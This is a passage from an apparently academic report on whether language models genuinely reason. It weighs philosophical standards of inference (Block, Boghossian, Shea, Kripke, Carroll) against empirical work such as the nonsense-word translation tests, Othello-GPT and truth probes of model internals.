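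Kempt and Lavie think "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of earlier models, but that reasoning models can use their own output to find a mistake and try another approach, which parrots can't. They also complain that critics compare machines with Aristotle or Newton, when most people don't reason like that most of the time.

They concede that simulated reasoning is brittle, lacks common sense and involves no understanding. They even grant that models can't perform strictly valid deduction, because a model's output depends on probabilities and not on a causal grasp of the world. They didn't need to concede this last point, because a model that put nearly all the probability on valid conclusions would still draw them reliably. Whether real models do this has to be tested.

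The comparison with children shows that learning by imitation doesn't rule out reasoning. But it doesn't guarantee it, since one pupil may learn a general method from copying while another only remembers examples.

### Meaning from nonsense

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, tried to show how much a system can do with patterns alone. They replaced most or all of the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives) in ordinary passages with random pronounceable strings, but kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "with", and endings such as "-ing". Then they asked language models to translate the result into normal English. The strings had no systematic relation to the words they replaced, so there was no cipher to decode.

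The sentence "He dragged a second chair" was garbled into "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". On its own, the garbled version could describe someone buying a used book or eating a toasted bagel. When it appeared in a longer passage that was just as garbled, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair".

A model might restore a garbled text by recognising the original from its training, so the researchers also used new texts. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a garbled report about an American football player on the day the original appeared. The model correctly translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as 88 receptions for 884 yards, and it recovered the details of a one-year, $12 million contract. But it got both teams wrong and changed years of mediocrity to years of steady growth. Another test used a garbled Reddit question about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 reconstructed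 it as a question about whether the flavouring MSG was safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef.

In the most extreme version, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced every content word in a passage about American law with "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the point, that federal law prevails over conflicting state law. It also named Massachusetts, which was in the original but not in the masked text, so it may have drawn on memory of the passage or of the legal history. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas doubt that models simply retrieved the passage, because none recovered its example about labels on hearing aids, and Gemini wrote about cigarette warnings instead. They offer these cases as illustrations, with a full account of the results still to come.

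One explanation of the results treats language as a stock of patterns. Some are fixed phrases, and others are abstract templates, like the one shared by "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "He baked her a muffin". Each pattern narrows down what a sentence could mean, and many together may leave few possibilities. People similarly use the surrounding words to read a blurred one. On this account, readers reach the meaning by matching patterns, so it makes no sense to say that a model matches patterns instead of understanding.

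People who hold this view think most human thought is pattern-matching too. Adults who can define an even number still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd number. On this view, people produce rigorous logic and mathematics by combining pattern-matching with tools such as numerals, diagrams and written notation.

The experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that models haphazardly stitch phrases together, and it shows that they are sensitive to the structure of a text. But the task is nearly the opposite of deduction. From "All zawks are ghancs" and "All ghancs are phrues", a reader can conclude that all zawks are phrues without knowing what any of these words mean. Such content-independent computation depends on separating content from process. The models in the experiment succeeded by guessing what the words were about, and their mistakes also sounded plausible. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas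 themselves say that this kind of translation depends on not separating content from process.

### Does imitation spoil the test?

The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that what is dimly said is dimly thought. *AI and its consequences for the written word* suggests that people now reverse this and assume that what is clearly said is clearly thought. The article notes that this inference isn't valid.

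In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) disputes a commentary in *Nature* that argued that language models already have general intelligence by the standard we apply to people. Salvaggio objects that the AI industry has turned the philosophers' tests into a "design brief". Engineers build systems to produce the signs of thought, so it is circular to use the same signs to show that the systems think.

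A ratio makes the objection more exact. How far a sign supports the claim that a system thinks depends on

P(sign | the system thinks) / P(sign | the system does not think)

Fluent conversation is evidence of thought only if something that thinks is more likely to produce it than something that doesn't. Before language models, almost nothing without a mind could hold an open-ended conversation, so the ratio of those two likelihoods was huge. A network trained on trillions of words written by people who think will probably sound thoughtful whether or not it thinks, so the ratio falls towards one and fluency is very weak evidence of thought. It doesn't become evidence *against* thought, though critics sometimes write as if it did. The problem is most serious for Cappelen and Dever, because our confidence that something has answered a question rests on signs like fluency.

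However, the objection assumes that a system can show the signs of doing something without doing it. That is true of a confident tone, a sympathetic phrase or the word "therefore", but not of a correct answer to a new sum or of a new proof, since a text that only looks like a proof will fail when a checker reaches the missing step. OpenAI's model could not have solved the unit distance problem just by sounding like a mathematician. Salvaggio accepts something similar about programming, because code either runs or doesn't. The charge of circularity also fails for such tasks, since developers can train a chess program by rewarding wins and then fairly judge it by whether it beats new opponents.

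The objection still applies where no such check exists. People ask models for advice, interpretation and comfort, and an unsound but persuasive argument will do well both in training on human preferences and in any later test that relies on the same kind of judge. Even a correct proof shows only that the system solved the problem, which it might have done by a general method, by trying a great many combinations, or by the loose recall that Kambhampati describes.

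Descartes's test of range is harder to pass through fluency alone, because sounding right in one conversation doesn't help a system succeed at every other kind of task. He expected machines to fail because their parts suited particular jobs. A single language model now does thousands of jobs, which he didn't foresee, yet models that solve very hard problems still fail at some easy ones. People have odd gaps too, as the trouble with 798 shows. We therefore learn little from counting failures unless we also ask what causes them.

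## The view that it depends on how the answer is produced

If it matters what causes a system's failures, it may also matter what causes its successes. Block (1981) argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could give the same replies to anything anyone might say to them, but only one of them might be intelligent, because of how they produce those replies. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

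### A machine that looks up its replies

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in that time. The programmers keep the conversations in which the second speaker's replies all make sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and record them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

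This machine would pass any one-hour Turing test, however good the judge, and it has replies ready for all the questions the judge didn't ask. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and the machine only found it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be superb, but we can't judge from them how well the man plays chess.

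If Block is right, intelligence can't just be the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Performance could still be good evidence of reasoning, just as superb games are usually good evidence of a superb player.

The philosopher Michael Dummett wrote that if a Martian or a robot behaved as speakers of a language do, we could credit it with knowing the language, however different its internal mechanisms were. Block partly agrees, since he would still call Martians intelligent if we traded and argued with them for years and then found that their minds worked quite differently from ours. His argument rules out only one way of producing sensible replies, so the fact that a language model works differently from a brain does not prove that it doesn't reason.

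Some philosophers reject Block's conclusion altogether. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not its inner processing. That behaviour has at least one obvious gap, since the machine can't discuss anything that happened after its programmers finished. Block answers that a castaway who has missed the last 25 years of news can still be intelligent.

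### The size of the table

Nobody could build Block's machine. He supposes that there are 10^15 sensible sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes 10^1,500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He doesn't think this matters, because a claim about what intelligence consists of has to hold for every logically possible machine, even one that is physically impossible.

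The size matters a great deal for real language models, though. As Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, points out, a lookup table needs a separate line for every input, so it grows exponentially as inputs get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different texts of 1,000 tokens is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

Most of these texts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^1,000 texts would remain. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, or about 10^11, and no model could be made large enough to store 10^1,000 entries. The training text couldn't supply the entries either, since ten trillion tokens make only ten billion passages of 1,000 tokens each. A language model therefore can't be a table of this kind.

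This suggests a way to repair the claim that Block attacked. Perhaps intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially. Block replies that this concedes his main point, because it adds a condition on how the system works inside. He also offers another counterexample, which needs no giant table. In it, a computer calculates the path of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would have typed. Block thinks it would imitate someone doing philosophy without doing philosophy itself. This example is less convincing than the table, because the computer simulates in detail everything that happens in a thinking brain. Someone who believes thinking is a kind of processing could reasonably say that the simulation thinks.

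### Between a table and a rule

A table that gives the sum of any two numbers of up to 20 digits needs 10^40 entries. A child can do the same sums with a table of 100 single-digit additions and a rule for carrying. The child has memorised the small table, but reuses it for every column of every sum. Shea notes that a neural network as a whole isn't like a lookup table, because many later steps can reuse a result computed in an early layer. So the difficult question about language models is how general their reusable parts are.

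Inferring the answer from the training objective would be the redescription fallacy. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses, and argues that "pattern matching" describes the problem fairly well but barely describes the procedure.

Sceptics often suggest that language models produce their answers by interpolation. Suppose a pupil knows the squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 10, plots them on a graph and joins neighbouring points with straight lines. To estimate the square of 6.5, the pupil reads 42.5 off the graph, close to the true answer of 42.25. But if the pupil extends the last line to estimate the square of 20, the answer is 290 instead of 400. The method works well between the known points (interpolation) and badly beyond them (extrapolation), whereas multiplying a number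 by itself works everywhere. Sceptics therefore see a model's failures on unfamiliar problems as a sign that it hasn't learned the rule.

With text, it is harder to say what counts as lying between known cases. The argument "All blargs are zimons; Fred is a blarg; so Fred is a zimon" uses words unlike almost anything in a model's training text, but it has the same form as many textbook examples. A model that had learned the form could handle this argument by interpolation. So "it only interpolates" isn't an objection until the critic says which similarities the model relies on. If the model consistently relies on similarities of form, it is doing something very like applying a rule.

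### Jerry loves Paul

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a reason to doubt that neural networks could explain human thought. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". This is an example of systematicity, which means that anyone who can think one thought can also think others built from the same parts. The usual explanation is that the meaning of a sentence depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together. A conventional computer program can work this way because it uses symbols that stay the same wherever they appear. Neural networks don't have such symbols built in, so a network might conceivably learn to process "Jerry loves Paul" but not "Paul loves Jerry".

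Deduction depends on the same ability. To infer "the streets are wet" from "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and "it is raining", a system has to treat "it is raining" as the same item in both premises, even though it is only part of the first premise.

Fodor and Pylyshyn questioned whether neural networks offered a new theory of the mind by presenting their supporters with a dilemma. Either the networks aren't systematic, in which case they can't explain human thought, or they are systematic, but only because they are another way of building a machine that manipulates symbols. Only the first half of the dilemma counts against the claim that a language model reasons, because a network that manipulated symbols according to their structure would work just as Fodor and Pylyshyn thought minds do.

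Researchers have tested systematicity with artificial languages, which let them control what a network is trained on. Millière and Buckner review the results for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. If a word appears only as a subject in training, transformers can nearly always handle it as an object. At first, they did very badly on sentences nested more deeply than any in training. Researchers later traced these failures partly to quirks in how the test represented its sentences, and transformers did much better once those quirks were removed.

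Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni then trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated languages, so that it learned to work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It followed new instructions as accurately as people did, and made similar mistakes. But critics found that it failed on trivial variations, such as an instruction that required more repetitions than any in its training. People aren't perfectly systematic either, so a network with lapses might still be a good model of human thought, but it would be too unreliable to use as a proof assistant.

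### What makes a step an inference

Philosophers disagree about what a step from one thought to another must involve to count as an inference. The strictest well-known standard is Boghossian's taking condition, which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason. Other standards concern only the mechanism that produces the conclusion, so researchers could in principle look inside a network to see whether it meets them. For example, the argument "if it is raining, the streets are wet; it is raining; so the streets are wet" follows modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". A system could reach the same conclusion by association, because rain and wet streets often go together. But if the first premise were "if it is raining, the streets are dry", such a system would still conclude that the streets were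 wet.

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) set a demanding standard for the mechanism but don't require conscious thought. They define a "bare inferential transition" as a step between thoughts that have parts, as sentences do. "Bananas are yellow" divides properly only into certain units, whereas any piece of a picture of a banana still shows something. A rule built into the system has to produce the step because of how these parts are arranged, with nothing else intervening. The rule also has to be logical. A mind wired to go straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" wouldn't meet this standard, because its rule is about the weather.

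A system's rule of inference can't just be another statement stored in the system, because the system would then need a further rule to apply that statement, and so on forever. Lewis Carroll pointed out this regress in 1895. So a language model's ability to recite modus ponens is no evidence that the model reasons by it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think people make these transitions without noticing. In one experiment they describe, volunteers read a statement such as "if P then Q" for two and a half seconds. Then P flashed up for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice. This primed them to respond to Q, but when Q flashed up instead, it did not prime them to respond to P. An association formed by reading about P and Q together would be expected to work in both directions, whereas modus ponens works only from P to Q.

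To show that a language model meets this standard, researchers would have to find that it represents "it is raining" as a separable part of the conditional, and that it draws the conclusion because this part matches the other premise. If they changed that part inside the network to "it is Tuesday", the model should stop concluding from the rain that the streets are wet. Test scores alone wouldn't show whether a model has the rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a system may have a rule and seldom act on it, because other processes interfere. So a model that rejects the argument about flying whales might still have the logical rule but be overridden by a strong bias toward plausible conclusions, though anyone who claims this needs evidence of the rule from inside the model.

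Shea calls a step content-specific if it is reliable only because of what its particular inputs and outputs are about. The step from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is reliable because dogs bark, and it doesn't help us draw conclusions about parrots. By contrast, anyone who can infer that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal should be able to infer that Oleg is skittish because Oleg is a meerkat and all meerkats are skittish. Shea calls this kind of step "non-content-specific", and this report calls it content-independent computation. The distinction requires neither sentence-like parts nor logic. For example, software that measures the similarity of any two stored situations by the same calculation also takes non-content-specific steps. Shea thinks that human concepts are powerful because people can use the same concept in both kinds of step.

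A network would meet Shea's standard if one mechanism performed modus ponens whether the premises were about rain, meerkats or tax. If researchers disabled it, the model should lose all these inferences, not just the ones about rain. Researchers have found circuits that come close to this in some networks. Shea's distinction applies to the patterns of activity that represent things, not to the arithmetic underneath. Every network multiplies and adds in the same way whatever the text is about, even if it has learned only associations, so shared arithmetic isn't enough to meet the standard. In networks that classify images, for example, he thinks the steps between layers are often content-specific, with different arrangements of edges leading to different shapes.

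Cameron Buckner, who co-wrote the survey with Millière, proposes a lower bound for inference that is meant to include animals without language. On his account, an animal can infer by comparing its situation with others it knows, using rich representations, such as mental maps, and heuristics that work well in its environment. An animal that sees rain might group the scene with other wet scenes and tread carefully, without any thought of the form "if P then Q". Newen and Sreckovic, in *Rethinking Inference*, also deny that inference requires language or explicitly following rules. *How to reason without words* goes further, arguing that human inference from premises also depends on judging similarity and categorizing.

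To meet Buckner's standard, a language model would need general procedures that respond to the structure of a situation, instead of memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. It might handle the wet streets example by comparing it with other cases in which one thing leads to another. Buckner's standard seems sensible for deciding whether crows or apes reason, but it is too lenient for deduction. Someone who judges an argument by its resemblance to good arguments may well accept the one about black dogs, in which the premises and conclusion are all true but the conclusion doesn't follow. A model could therefore reason in Buckner's sense and still be bad at deduction.

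The Brains Blog's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) suggests that there is a continuum from merely causal steps to conscious inference in language, and that where to draw a line depends on the context. For deduction, the line should probably be close to Shea's, but the rule must also be valid. A system that always inferred "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q" would ignore content completely and make the same mistake every time. It is less clear that deduction needs the sentence-like format. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would answer that the format explains how a system can respond to logical form at all. But if a network used some other format and applied a valid rule equally well to every subject, there would be little reason to deny that it was deducing.

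### Plus and quus

These standards assume that we can find out which rule a system follows. In a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised a famous problem for this assumption. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

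x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the person meant quus, the right answer to the new sum is 5. This suggestion is ridiculous, but the sceptic wants to know what makes it false. The person's past answers can't, since they all fit quus as well as they fit addition. The person might remember learning to add by counting two piles of objects together, but the sceptic can then ask whether "count" had an equally strange meaning.

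For anyone testing a language model, this is partly a problem of evidence. Any finite set of results fits infinitely many rules. A model that gets 10,000 examples of modus ponens right might be following a rule that goes wrong when the premises are longer than 300 words. We normally assume the simpler rule, but this is risky with a trained network. If Kambhampati is right that models have an inference horizon, their arithmetic will be rather like quus, correct for sums up to a certain length and wrong after that. Testers can check longer sums, but there will always be even longer ones they haven't checked.

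Looking inside the machine helps with this problem. In Block's machine, researchers would find a tape and a search procedure. In a machine that computed quus, they might find a component that checks whether each number is less than 57. If they found a mechanism that added two digits, carried, and moved to the next column, they would have good reason to expect correct answers even to sums nobody had tried.

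Block accepts that people might be able to converse indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, and that his machine would still run out of stored replies. But he argues that we can't describe what people could do in those conditions without saying something about the mechanisms in their minds. So even a claim about what a system could do in principle is about more than its behaviour.

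Kripke's sceptic doubts, more radically, whether there is any fact about which rule the system follows. A mechanism is finite too. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can't show a sum above 99,999,999. We say that it adds but runs out of room. We could also say that it perfectly computes a function that matches addition up to that limit and gives an error message beyond it. The first description seems right because the manufacturer meant the calculator to add.

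Nobody designed the arithmetic inside a language model, but training might play the role that design would. Millière and Buckner describe theories on which a learning process can give an internal state a function by selecting it for what it contributes to success. A wrong sum would then be a failure to do what training had selected the mechanism to do. This gives a standard of error for cases like those in training. It is less help with much longer sums, because training included only a finite number of examples and would have equally rewarded addition and a quus-like function that matches addition on those examples but differs on longer sums.

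Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum put the sceptic aside. They accept that there may be some indeterminacy about which rules a mind contains, but think that psychology needs an account of inference anyway. They do consider one odd candidate rule, which leads to the usual conclusion except after a particular kind of blow to the head, when it leads to "Bob Dylan is Jesus". They say that this isn't a rule of the mind, because the blow disrupts the brain at a lower level than thought, so the strange conclusion is a malfunction.

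That answer works only where we can tell a malfunction from normal operation. In a language model, a wrong sum might come from limited numerical precision, which looks like a malfunction, or from a crude heuristic that the model learned in training. The heuristic could be interfering with a rule for addition, or it could be all that the model has. Researchers can try to find out by disabling the heuristic and checking whether the model then adds correctly. This won't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but the sceptic can't be satisfied about people either. Mathematicians have finite brains, have done a finite number of sums and sometimes make mistakes, so if the sceptic's argument showed that no language model ever adds or uses modus ponens, it would show the same about them. Anyone who thinks that people follow rules and models don't needs a different argument, perhaps that people have reasons for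 the conclusions they draw.

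## The view that inference needs a thinker with reasons

Someone who believes the streets are wet because it rained last night has a reason for that belief, and can usually say what it is. Some philosophers hold that a step from one thought to another is an inference only if the thinker has a reason in this way, however reliable the mechanism behind the step. The best-known version of this view is Paul Boghossian's taking condition, which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) limits the condition to reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily, even if it is quick and easy.

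### When one thought merely causes another

One belief can cause another without the second being inferred from the first. Boghossian borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man believes he sees Aline, and this makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt. He then comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other.

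Requiring a more direct causal link might rule out this story, where the causes run through the coffee, but it wouldn't rule out another of Boghossian's examples. Whenever a habitually depressed man thinks that he is having fun, he then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but the man doesn't treat his fun as evidence of suffering. People who think that language models only imitate reasoning suspect that something similar happens in the models.

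Boghossian thinks the taking condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone claims to infer it in one step from the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic, without knowing Andrew Wiles's proof. Boghossian assumes that the theorem follows from the axioms, so the step would never lead from truth to falsehood. Yet it hardly seems to be an inference. He thinks this is because no ordinary person could see the axioms as supporting the theorem without a proof in between.

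These examples show that one belief causing another isn't enough for inference, but they don't show that the thinker must also take the premises to support the conclusion. Someone who cares only about mechanisms could say that the depressed man's step depends on an association between two particular thoughts, and that nobody's mind contains a rule leading straight from the axioms to Fermat's theorem. Boghossian's better argument is that reasoning is something people do to work out what their beliefs support. If conclusions just popped into our heads, we would have to ask whether to accept them, and answering that would take the kind of reasoning he describes.

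### Achilles and the tortoise

It is hard to say what taking is. It might be a belief that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true as well. *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), a comic dialogue by Lewis Carroll, shows what goes wrong if this belief becomes another premise. It starts with a step from Euclid's geometry:

(A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are also equal to one another.

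(B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third line.

(Z) So those two sides are equal to one another.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to accept another statement:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The tortoise accepts C but still not Z. It points out that someone might accept A, B and C without seeing that Z follows from them. So Achilles has to add D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then E for the same reason. Months later he is still adding steps, and the tortoise has counted 1,001.

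The tortoise accepts every statement that Achilles adds, but accepting statements is different from drawing a conclusion from them. However many statements a reasoner accepts, they still have to draw the conclusion themselves.

Critics use the same regress against the taking condition. If a thinker reaches a conclusion through a belief that the premises support it, the thinker apparently has to infer the conclusion from that belief. That inference would need a further taking, and so on. Boghossian considered several ways to avoid the regress, one of which is that taking just means that the thinker would cite the premises if asked. He rejects this because what people would say about their reasons is only evidence of what moved them. By this argument, a chatbot's readiness to cite its premises doesn't show that it drew its conclusion because of them.

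Perhaps taking means following a rule. Suppose someone has a rule of answering every email immediately. To follow it, they have to notice that an email has arrived and conclude that the rule requires an answer now. So following a rule involves inference, and explaining inference as rule-following is circular. Boghossian (2012) nevertheless held that inference is rule-following, and that nobody can analyse rule-following any further. Wright (2012), commenting on the paper, thought we should drop the taking condition instead. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference, but doesn't claim that it is incoherent.

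Boghossian is more hopeful in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018). He now thinks that the most basic takings come from intuition, a vivid impression that whenever premises of a given form are true, the conclusion must be true too. These takings then guide the thinker without further inference. He compares this to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. This general intention controls the stroke without the player working anything out.

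The comparison stops the regress, but it also helps the critics. If some process in the player carries out the intention, a similar process might lead straight from premises to conclusion, without the thinker taking the premises to support the conclusion. Boghossian would reply that nobody could be responsible for a conclusion reached this way. His case then depends on responsibility and gets little support from Carroll's regress.

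*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test for theories of inference, based on Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it". It is similarly odd to say "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". To pass the test, a theory has to explain why this second statement is odd, but it need not start from the taking condition. Boghossian thinks taking explains the oddity well.

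### Reasons as commitments

The philosopher Robert Brandom explains reasons in terms of what people can demand of each other. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts that Rex is a dog is committed to that claim and to others that follow from it, such as that Rex is an animal. The assertion also rules out the claim that Rex is a cat, and it gives listeners the right to ask for a defence. On this account, to infer that Rex is an animal is to acknowledge a further commitment that one can be asked to defend. Speakers keep score of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say.

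Brandom contrasts a person with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be just as accurate, but the person also knows that a red thing is coloured and isn't green. Language models do much better than this parrot. A chatbot that calls Rex an animal will explain why, answer objections and sometimes withdraw the claim.

It is less clear that a chatbot is committed to anything. A person who keeps contradicting themselves loses credibility and may have to apologise. A chatbot can defend a claim in one conversation and deny it in another, with no memory of the first, and an annoyed user will probably blame the company. There would be a better case for calling a model committed to its claims if it kept them consistent across conversations and gave them up when someone refuted the premises behind them.

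### Whether reason chooses its ends

Boghossian leaves aside reasoning about what to do, and the philosophy professor Sasha Mudd argues in a 2026 *Aeon* essay that machines fall short at this kind of reasoning. Her essay, which Science and Culture Today quotes at length, begins with a lecture in which a well-known computer scientist said that language models optimise and get better at it with experience, and that this is intelligence.

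Optimising means finding the best way to reach a goal that has already been set. *AI can learn a lesson from Hume and Kant* (The Philippine Star, 2026) gives the example of a navigation program, which finds the quickest route to a place it didn't choose. David Hume thought that human reason was limited in much the same way. In 1739 he called reason "the slave of the passions", meaning that desires set our ends and reason only works out how to achieve them. Immanuel Kant disagreed. On Mudd's account of Kant, we can also use reason to judge whether an end is worth pursuing, whether we can will it without contradiction, and whether pursuing it treats other people as persons or as mere tools.

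A follower of Hume can reply that people didn't choose their most basic desires either. These came from evolution and upbringing, much as a model's goals come from training and its instructions. Prospect's *It's David Hume's world* describes Hume as blurring the line between people and the rest of nature, and this reply does the same. Kant's followers can answer that people can examine their desires and reject some. Chatbots also object to some of the goals users give them, but a follower of Hume would say that these objections only serve other goals from their training.

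The philosopher Yuk Hui is stricter than Mudd. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, he thinks machines by definition cannot have moral autonomy in Kant's sense, which means giving oneself laws on the basis of reason, because they always follow rules that someone else imposed. If this is true by definition, no experiment could count against it. His argument also fits language models less well than ordinary programs, since nobody writes the rules that a model learns, though developers decide what to reward. Another essay in Aeon, inspired by Kant and Hegel, suggests that people might recreate freedom in machines if they first broke it down into its parts.

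Whether models can deduce doesn't depend on whether reason can judge goals. A swindler who has never questioned the goal of getting rich can still deduce correctly which customers will be easiest to cheat. If Kant is right that reason also judges goals, something could be excellent at deduction and still lack an important part of reason.

### Animals, children and habits

Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists think standards like Boghossian's are too intellectual, because such standards exclude animals and much unconscious human reasoning. Hilary Kornblith cites the piping plover, a small bird that nests on the ground. When a possible predator comes near, the plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the animal away from the nest and then flies off. If it learns from experience that a particular animal is harmless, it stops pretending when that animal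 comes near. A frog, by contrast, will go on swallowing metal pellets as if they were flies. Kornblith concludes that the plover is reasoning, because it combines what it sees with what it remembers.

Boghossian accepts that his standard excludes the plover. He says the word "inference" covers several things, and he is interested in a kind with three features. The thinker makes the premises their reason for the conclusion, the reason can be good or bad, and the thinker is responsible for having reasoned well or badly. He thinks animals lack the necessary control over their thoughts. He also excludes the visual system, because nobody blames a person for its unconscious "inferences". He excludes machines because we might hold their designers or users responsible for the reasoning, but not the machines.

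Boghossian wants his account of inference to include children. In one example, a child named Jack is playing hide-and-seek and sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that she wouldn't have left it there if she were behind that tree, so she must be behind another one. Jack probably isn't thinking about premises and conclusions. Boghossian answers that a thinker can tacitly take premises to support a conclusion, much as people follow the rules for using a phone. They follow the rules deliberately at first and later without thinking, but can often recall them when something goes wrong.

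Allowing tacit taking makes it harder to exclude machines. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a logical rule built into a mind is enough for implicit taking, and they reserve explicit taking for steps the thinker is also disposed to endorse. If they are right, a language model with a suitable logical mechanism could meet part of Boghossian's condition without conscious thought. Boghossian needs a tacit state that does more than make the rule operate, but it is hard to say what more it does, except that it belongs to someone we hold responsible.

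Mark Richard suggests that responsibility doesn't require the thinker to carry out the reasoning. Suppose a light won't go on, and it occurs to someone that they probably pulled a wire loose when they changed the bulb. They don't know how they arrived at this belief, but they can decide whether to keep it, so they can be responsible for it. Boghossian replies that making this decision properly would take explicit reasoning about whether the belief follows. This seems right, but it shows only that a responsible thinker must be able to check conclusions this way, not that every inference includes a check.

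### Whether a model has beliefs

Boghossian defines inference as a movement between beliefs or suppositions. If language models have neither, they don't infer anything, even when they prove theorems. If Cappelen and Dever's argument from ordinary conversation works, we can attribute beliefs to models without examining their internals. Other philosophers want evidence from inside the network before they attribute beliefs to it.

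Millière and Buckner summarise four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein proposed in 2024 for calling an internal state belief-like. Accuracy means that such states should track the truth. Coherence requires them to fit together, so that a model which represents "whales are mammals" as true represents "whales are not mammals" as false. Uniformity requires one method of reading the states to work across subjects, such as whales and tax. Use requires the model to rely on these states when it produces its answers. People's beliefs aren't perfectly accurate or coherent either, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from models.

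Researchers look for such states with a probe, a small classifier they train to read some feature from a network's internal activity. To find a representation of truth, they give the model statements they know to be true or false and train the probe to tell which are which. Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular methods of this kind and found that the probes did worse than chance on the negations of their training statements.

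A probe that had learned nothing would get about half of the negated sentences right, so one that does much worse has probably learned something other than truth. For example, it might respond to how well "whales" goes with "mammals". It would then mark "whales are not mammals" as true and "whales are not fish" as false, both wrongly. Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes may have picked up something like whether a sentence is simple, positive and likely to appear on Wikipedia.

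Later work suggests, however, that the probes were partly at fault. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found two patterns in the activity of several models. One distinguished true statements from false ones whether or not they contained "not", while the other reversed when a statement was negated. A probe trained only on positive statements can't tell these patterns apart, which would explain why it fails on negated ones. This finding makes it more likely that models represent truth coherently, though a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds.

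Experiments on Othello-GPT, discussed in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), give clearer evidence that a network uses the information it encodes. Researchers trained this small network on lists of moves from the game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Probes of its internal activity showed whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered the activity that stood for a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But the network also relied partly on a patchwork of heuristics, which counts against its having a single coherent picture of the game.

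Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models represent the world than that they have beliefs, desires and intentions, because beliefs, desires and intentions must also work together to produce action. They think the crucial question is whether a chatbot's output is stable enough to be best explained by goals. Chatbots' behaviour in games suggests that they may make plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein judge the evidence inconclusive. They also mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that handles "A is B" fails with "B is A". Such a gap makes it doubtful that a single belief lies behind both sentences.

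Degrees of belief are even harder to measure. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whose work Millière and Buckner describe, find problems with all three usual methods. A model's stated confidence depends partly on random sampling. Asking the same question many times gives results that depend on the sampling settings. A token's probability isn't a degree of belief either, since a model might give "yes" a low probability only because it is likely to say "certainly" instead.

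David Chalmers suggests looking for "generalised propositional attitudes", which would serve some of the functions of human beliefs and desires but not share all their features. This seems a sensible way to study models, but such states might not be enough to meet the taking condition. A model could represent "it rained" and "the streets are wet" without representing the first as a reason for the second.

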